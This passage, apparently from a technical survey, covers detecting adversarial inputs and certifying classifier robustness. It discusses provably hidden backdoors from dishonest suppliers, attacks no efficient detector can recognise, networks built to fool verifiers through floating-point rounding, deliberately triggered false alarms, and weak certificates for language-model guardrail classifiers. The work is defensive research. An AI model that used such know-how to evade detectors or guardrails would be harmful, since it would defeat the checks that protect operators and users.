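As an alternative, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose asking the model about random inputs far from the suspicious one. Suppose the true answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for a + b is the answer for a plus the answer for b. To get a reliable answer for an input x, the buyer can split x into two random parts, ask the model about each, add the results, and repeat this with several different splits. If each part looks like an ordinary input on its own, the supplier cannot tell which questions to answer falsely, and a model that is usually right gives a good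 result. The researchers proved versions of this for linear rules, polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the labels of photographs, so the method does not yet help an image classifier.

### Attacks that look like ordinary inputs

Even an honest trainer with an ideal detector can face attacks that no efficient program can recognise. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) call an attack transferable if its inputs fool every defender with limited computing resources and no such defender can tell them from ordinary inputs. They constructed a classification task with such an attack using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it.

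A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, contains a simpler example that needs only standard public-key encryption. Every ordinary input consists of a public key, a visible bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The true label is always the encrypted bit. The task is very easy to learn because a classifier only has to read the visible bit.

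An attacker encrypts one random bit and leaves a second random bit visible. The two differ half the time, and the classifier is wrong when they do. A detector could catch these errors only by checking whether the bits match, which requires breaking the encryption. A different classifier would do no better, because nothing in the input reveals the true label without decryption. The attack therefore defeats every efficient defender, although one with unlimited computing time could decrypt the bit and avoid the error.

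The same version shows how to make any learning task open to this kind of attack by adding encrypted parts to its inputs. These additions are artificial, though, and no comparable attack is known for natural photographs. Głuch and colleagues proved that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build a cryptographic tool, so a simple task cannot have such an attack. They also proved that a task of bounded VC dimension always has a defence that tests inputs in batches and works even against attackers with unlimited computing time. This agrees with the 2020 result on batches.

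Their main theorem is that every classification task they consider has at least one of a defence, a transferable attack, or a watermark. A watermark is a hidden pattern of answers that the model's maker can use to prove ownership and that nobody else can remove. They suggest as a rule of thumb that, against an attacker with a computing budget of T, a defence with a budget of about T² is enough if any defence exists. In the later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, only defences and transferable attacks remain on the list when one side has about the square of the other's resources.

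### Detection compared with mitigation

A system can respond to an attack by flagging it or by answering correctly anyway. Gluch and Goldwasser compared these options in a game where the trainer publishes a model and an efficient attacker studies it, then sends the defender a batch of inputs. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch whenever the model's answers contain too many errors. In defence by mitigation, the defender returns new answers, which must be mostly correct unless it flags the batch. Neither defender may flag ordinary inputs often.

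For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A detector can serve as a mitigator by returning the model's answers together with its flag. Conversely, a detector can run a mitigator and compare its answers with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is mostly right and disagrees with the model on many inputs, the model must be wrong on many of them.

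This equivalence needs no cryptographic assumption. It covers both natural and artificial classification tasks, as long as the trainer is honest. Tramèr's conversion of detectors into robust classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation. Gluch and Goldwasser's conversion is efficient and doesn't restrict the size of the changes to an input, but its result is weaker because their mitigator may still flag inputs, while Tramèr's classifier has to answer all of them.

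The argument fails for generative tasks, such as writing text, in which an input can have many correct outputs. Two good models usually give different answers, so disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this type for which mitigation works but detection is impossible.

The task's inputs have levels of difficulty. A correct answer to an input at level k is also an input, at level k + √k or higher, and a model trained on K examples can answer correctly only up to about level K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next input. After about √K rounds, the attacker has an input just too hard for the model, which answers it incorrectly.

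Half of all inputs are encrypted, which hides their difficulty level. The attacker can make an encrypted input of the required level, and a detector cannot tell it from an ordinary one. A detector fails even if it has many more examples than the model's trainer. A mitigator can succeed because it doesn't need to know the level. It draws about √K additional examples (about a thousand if K is one million), enough to make it slightly more capable than the published model, and computes an answer on the encrypted data.

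The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: fully homomorphic encryption tied to users' identities, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can alter or forge. The limit applies only to detectors with bounded computing time, since a detector that could break the encryption could recover the levels. The task was built for the proof, and it is unknown whether detection is harder than mitigation for any natural generative task.

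### Why certificates within ε still hold

These limits don't contradict a robustness certificate, which guarantees only that a known network's prediction is stable within ε. The proof uses the network's weights and does not depend on the true labels, so limits on what a learner can infer from examples don't affect it.

An attack that looks like ordinary data doesn't invalidate a certificate either. In the encryption example, changing the visible bit changes the classifier's answer. If ε is large enough to allow that change, no input has a certificate, so a certify-or-reject detector rejects every input. If ε is smaller, the guarantee doesn't cover the attack.

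If a backdoor lets the supplier change an input's label within ε, a correct verifier cannot prove that the label is stable, so a detector that relies on the verifier rejects the input. The backdoor therefore causes false alarms instead of misses, and a buyer who requires certificates for most honest inputs will not accept the network. If a backdoor is provably hidden even from someone with the weights, no efficient verifier can certify most inputs of the honest network at radius ε, because it would then distinguish that network from the backdoored one.

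The buyer has to compute the certificates on the exact network that will run, because a dishonest supplier could falsify a report. Randomized smoothing helps because its certificates hold even if the supplier designed the underlying classifier maliciously. If the buyer adds the noise and counts the predicted labels, the supplier can still make the smoothed label wrong, or change it with perturbations larger than the certified radius. But apart from a small chance of sampling error, the supplier cannot make the label change within that radius.

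## Setting the radius and threshold, and handling rejected inputs

The norm and radius the designer chooses determine which attacks a guaranteed detector stops. The designer also has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate and what to do with each rejected input.

### Choosing a norm and a radius

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few altered images. It instead picks the ε that cuts each network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also chooses ε by how often attacks succeed. These rules make experiments easier to compare, but they would mislead a defender. A fragile classifier loses accuracy at smaller perturbations, so it gets a smaller ε even though it faces the same attackers.

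A defender should start from what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on the rules of adversarial research, describe five levels of freedom:

- The attacker receives an image and can make only changes that nobody would notice.
- The attacker receives an image and can make any change that preserves its content. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers don't mind.
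- The attacker can submit any input that looks genuine to a person.
- The attacker can submit any input with the required content, such as malware that still works.
- The attacker can submit anything.

A small ε covers only changes too small to notice. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends the largest ε for which no allowed change alters what an image shows, but calls norm limits a "toy game" for basic research. That value is best treated as an upper limit for a detector, because false alarms increase with ε.

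The effect of a given ε also depends on the input's units. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) rescales every measurement of network traffic to between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.05 then allows a change of several thousand bytes in a large byte count, which an attacker can achieve by padding the traffic. It also allows a change of 0.05 in a yes-or-no flag, which is impossible. The paper treats ε values below 0.15 as plausible for most traffic statistics and values from 0.30 to 0.50 as unrealistic.

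The certificate should use the same norm as the attacker's limit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) limits the attacker in ℓ∞ but certifies in ℓ2, and warns that its certificate doesn't fully cover the attacker's budget. If an attacker can change 20 features by 0.05 each, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22, so the certified radius must be at least that large. Detectors without a proof have a similar problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier missed far more attacks in a test with a different norm and a larger radius.

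Printing and scanning can change which norm gives the most effective attack. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to empty bubbles so that a classifier reads them as filled. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples made with six attacks. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks worked best on the digital images, but after printing and scanning, the most effective attack was ℓ1 (which limits the total size of the changes) or ℓ2, depending on the classifier. A designer who tested only digital images could have chosen the wrong norm.

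### Attacks that a norm does not describe

Some harmless-looking changes are very large in every norm. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, showed that small shifts and rotations fool standard classifiers. They also found that gradient attacks don't reliably find the worst case. A rotation and a shift together have only three parameters, so a tester can try a large grid of combinations instead.

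Attackers can also alter physical objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on several commercial systems. The overall success rate was much lower than expected, likely in part because these systems commonly remember signs by location. Tests on a classifier alone can therefore overestimate the danger to a whole vehicle, but some attacks did succeed every time against particular functions.

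### Certified detection of patches

A patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, can have very large ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but designers can still certify detection by using the limit on the patch's area.

The detector makes many copies of the received picture and masks a different square in each. The squares overlap enough that a patch of the permitted size, wherever it is, fits entirely inside at least one of them. The detector rejects the picture if any masked copy's label differs from the unmasked picture's label.

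Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean stop sign "stop". An attacker adds a sticker, and the classifier now labels the full picture "speed limit". One mask hides the whole sticker, so that masked copy is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean sign and is still labelled "stop". Because this label differs from the full picture's label, the detector rejects the picture, whatever is printed on the sticker.

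This proof fails if even one masked copy of the clean picture has a wrong label. The attacker can put the sticker under that mask and try to give the full picture and all the other copies the same wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a detector called HiCert, which rejects a picture if any masked copy either disagrees with the full picture's label or agrees with confidence below a threshold. A clean picture can then have a certificate as long as every wrongly labeled masked copy has confidence below the threshold. If a sticker changes the full picture's label, the copy that hides the sticker will either disagree with the new label or have low confidence, so HiCert will reject the picture.

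The table shows results on ImageNet for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. The classifier labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. The last two columns come from the paper's breakdown of its results.

| Confidence threshold | Correct and certified | Correct, certified and accepted when clean | All clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 24.1% |
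| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 34.9% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 86.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every correctly labelled image, but it rejects about half of them even without a patch. Its robust accuracy with detection is 42.4%, compared with 69.3% for the simpler rule. The extra certificates are still useful, because an attacker can't get those images accepted with a wrong label. In one test with real patch attacks on ImageNet, HiCert protected 94% of images, compared with 67.2% for the simpler rule. HiCert is therefore suitable only where a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

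Masking can also recover the correct label instead of rejecting the picture. Recovery is usually harder to certify, partly because many recovery methods classify small pieces of the picture, whereas detection uses copies that show almost all of it (*PatchCensor*, 2021). Earlier masking methods couldn't certify the label of a picture that an attacker had already altered. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solved this by applying up to four masks at once. On ImageNet, with 16-by-16-pixel patches, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on altered pictures.

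### How many clean images the threshold needs

A sensitivity check's true false alarm rate will differ from its target, because the designer sets the threshold on only a sample of clean images. The table shows the range that contains the true rate in 95% of such calibrations, assuming the images are independent:

| Clean images | Target 1% | Target 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03–3.6% | 1.6–9.9% |
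| 1,000 | 0.5–1.7% | 3.7–6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8–1.2% | 4.6–5.4% |

Keeping the true rate within a tenth of its target takes about 38,000 images for a 1% target (a true rate between 0.9% and 1.1%) and 7,300 for a 5% target. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 38,000 of them contain much less information than 38,000 separate photographs.

Even a well-calibrated threshold becomes inaccurate when the inputs change, perhaps because of a new camera or darker winter afternoons. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution, and the average rises by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false alarms then produces 12.6%, and one set for 1% produces 3.4%. The error was much larger for the SAEgis detector when it was calibrated on medical images and tested on everyday ones.

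An operator can notice such drift by tracking the share of inputs the detector rejects. When attacks are rare, almost all rejections are false alarms, so this share is close to the false alarm rate. But recalibrating automatically on recent inputs is risky, because an attacker could submit many high-scoring inputs to push the threshold up.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 999,900 benign inputs, which is 49,995. Only 99 of the 50,094 rejected inputs are attacks, or about 0.2%.

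| False alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

The table assumes that the detection rate stays at 99%, but a threshold that gives fewer false alarms usually misses more attacks. Calibrating a detector for a false alarm rate of 0.01% is also hard, since only about ten of every 100,000 clean images would exceed the threshold.

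Designers often train detectors on equal numbers of normal and abnormal inputs, which makes abnormal inputs seem far more common than they are. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2022) describes a correction for detectors of unrelated images. If the detector outputs the probability that an input is normal, the designer can add a constant to the score from which that probability is calculated, based on how common abnormal inputs are expected to be. For one abnormal input in 10,000, the constant is the natural logarithm of 9,999, or about 9.2. This only moves the threshold and doesn't make the detector better at distinguishing normal from abnormal inputs. It is also hard to predict how common attacks will be, because attackers choose when to attack.

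How many misses a system can tolerate depends on how many successes the attacker needs. An attacker may need only one to open a door, but needs many to change an election. Kamal and colleagues derive a formula for the number of ballots an attacker must alter, assuming that every altered ballot fools the classifier and that officials discard ballots with two marks. If one candidate leads by 50% to 49%, and 1% of voters choose neither, altering about 2% of ballots erases the lead on average. If a detector caught 90% of altered ballots and officials counted those correctly by hand, the attacker would have to alter about 20%.

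### What to do with a rejected input

Human review works well when a delay is acceptable. The reviewer only has to say what the picture shows, not notice the alteration. But if each review takes 30 seconds, the 50,094 alarms in the example take about 417 hours, or more than four hours for each attack found. Reviewers can also make mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial images can fool people who have little time to look, and a reviewer who sees 500 unaltered images for every attack may become careless.

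A second check costs the operator almost nothing if the user can do it by entering a code, which might take an honest user ten seconds. The check should use a different kind of evidence, such as a code or an identity card, because an image that fools one classifier often fools another. Even when the average false alarm rate is low, the burden can be unfair, because a detector may reject the same person's face every day.

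A safe stop is the most disruptive response and has to be rare. Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can tolerate extra rejections because it can stop safely. But if the car relied on the detector once a minute, a 5% false alarm rate would stop it every 20 minutes on average. Slowing down or waiting for another view of the sign would be a more practical first response. Waiting helps with random false alarms but less with a printed attack, which may still work in the next view.

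### Causing false alarms on purpose

An attacker can also use the detector to cause harm. Someone could flood a moderation team with uploads that the detector rejects, so that a harmful one waits longer for review, or put up a sign that the detector rejects, so that cars stop. If the operator responds by loosening the threshold, the attacker also benefits because more adversarial inputs can get past the detector.

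A guaranteed detector is particularly easy to exploit in this way. Suppose it measures the distance to the decision boundary exactly, and an image lies 1.5ε away. The detector accepts the clean image, but rejects it after a change of 0.5ε towards the boundary. An attacker who can change images by up to ε can therefore make the detector reject every image within 2ε of a boundary. The share of images that the attacker can get rejected equals the detector's false alarm rate at twice the radius.

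The operator can limit this attack by restricting how many rejected inputs each account may submit and by making the submitter do the extra work. Neither measure helps a car that passes a sign put up by a stranger, so designers should choose a response to rejected inputs that remains safe even when an attacker triggers it.

### Rounding errors

Most robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Rounding errors like this can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

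Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, turned this into an attack. Their method finds the shortest direction to the decision boundary, moves the input by the certified radius, and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values until the label changes. A correct certificate should make this impossible. The table shows how often they succeeded when ordinary software measured the size of the change:

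| Classifier | Certificate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for MNIST | Exact formula | up to 23.24% |
| Very small MNIST network | β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Ordinary small MNIST network | Exact verifier | 15.83% |

When the attacks also had to keep the true size of the change within the radius, their success rate fell to about 5% on the random classifiers and at most 0.16% on the linear MNIST ones. These attacks work at the edge of the certified radius, sometimes differing from it only in the thirteenth decimal place, so a detector with a fixed ε is vulnerable to them only on images whose true safe radius is almost exactly ε.

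Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the error depends on the model and data. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier that they could still attack after reducing the certified radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. This reduced the success rate of their attacks on the random classifiers to zero.

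Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that the danger from floating-point rounding is tiny for normally trained networks but serious for tampered ones. He tested three image classifiers with a verifier that used exact arithmetic. False certificates existed only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search around ordinary test images at standard radii found none. He then added a million to every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the next layer. This would hardly change the network in exact arithmetic, but it greatly magnified the rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic.

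The altered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found label-changing inputs within the certified radius for 24 of them. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. A buyer who uses certificates to guard against a dishonest supplier therefore needs a verifier that accounts for rounding in the network itself. Murray's verifier does this in milliseconds per image and rejected all the false certificates he found. It certified noticeably fewer images only on CIFAR-10.

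### Differences between the verified and deployed systems

The verified network may also behave differently on the hardware that runs it. Computers can add the same numbers in different orders, and each order can give a different rounding error. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave badly only in a chosen environment. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. More precise verification doesn't help, because the deployed network doesn't use that precision. Fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces numbers evenly, may be a better basis for a proof because its rounding errors have a known limit.

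A proof can also leave out the steps that prepare an image for the network. Many systems subtract an average from each pixel value and divide the result by a standard deviation of about 0.25. A change of 0.01 in the image then becomes 0.04 at the network's input, so a certificate for changes of 0.01 at that input covers changes of only 0.0025 in the image.

Automatic cropping is worse because a tiny alteration to a photo could make a face recognition system shift its crop by several pixels, changing the network's input by far more than ε. The designer has to include such steps in the proof or work out the largest change they can cause. Compressing, retraining or updating the network also invalidates old certificates, so the operator has to compute new ones for the version that will run.

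### Guarantees for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier reads the text going into or out of a language model and flags harmful content. No one has a good measure of small changes in meaning, so its designers can't simply choose an ε. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead defined a set of harmful inputs using the classifier's internal features. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and took the features from each classifier's last hidden layer for 10,000 toxic texts.

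They drew a box around these points and calculated the lowest harm score inside it. This takes only one step of interval bound propagation, because the final score increases with a weighted sum of the features. If this lowest score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

All three classifiers failed this test, but the result has limited value. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002, far below the thresholds, so any box containing them had to fail. Ordinary testing would have found the same errors. The boxes also describe harmful text poorly. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of new toxic texts, and 44% of the test texts inside GPT-2's box were harmless. Nobody can convert a point in a box back into text, so a failure elsewhere in the box may not correspond to anything an attacker could write.

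Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated the share of each distribution that the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Yet GPT-2 had the lowest AUC on ordinary test data, at 82%, compared with 96% for BERT and 99% for Llama. The certified share seems to depend more on how well the distribution fits than on how safe the classifier is.

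Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts. It caught all 100 toxic test texts, although a sample of this size can't rule out a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The calculation is exact but covers only the classifier's final step. The harder problem is defining a set that contains the harmful texts an attacker could write and leaves out the harmless ones.

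### Matching the detector to the situation

A system can combine a certificate with a sensitivity check. If it rejects an input whenever either one does, the certificate's guarantee still holds, and the overall false alarm rate is at most the sum of their separate false alarm rates. The guarantee no longer holds if the system accepts an input whenever either one does. The system can also use the sensitivity check to order rejected inputs for human review, which doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as someone reviews them all.

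| Situation | Detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can make only small changes, and a certifiable network is accurate enough | Certificate | It stops every label-changing input within ε, including adaptive attacks |
| Attackers can put stickers of limited size on objects | Patch certificate | The limit on area replaces the norm |
| An existing classifier faces people who reuse ready-made adversarial images | Sensitivity check | It needs no new classifier, but a skilled attacker can probably evade it |
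| Users can crop, cover or redraw the images they upload | Sensitivity check, with human review | These changes are far larger than any useful ε |
| A camera controls a door | Both, with a code after a rejection | The certificate covers small changes, the check may catch some larger ones, and a code costs honest users little |
| The network comes from a supplier the buyer doesn't trust | Certificate that accounts for rounding | The buyer can compute it on the exact system that will run |
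| A guardrail classifier screens text for a language model | Sensitivity check, tested with adaptive attacks | Nobody has yet defined a suitable set of texts to certify |
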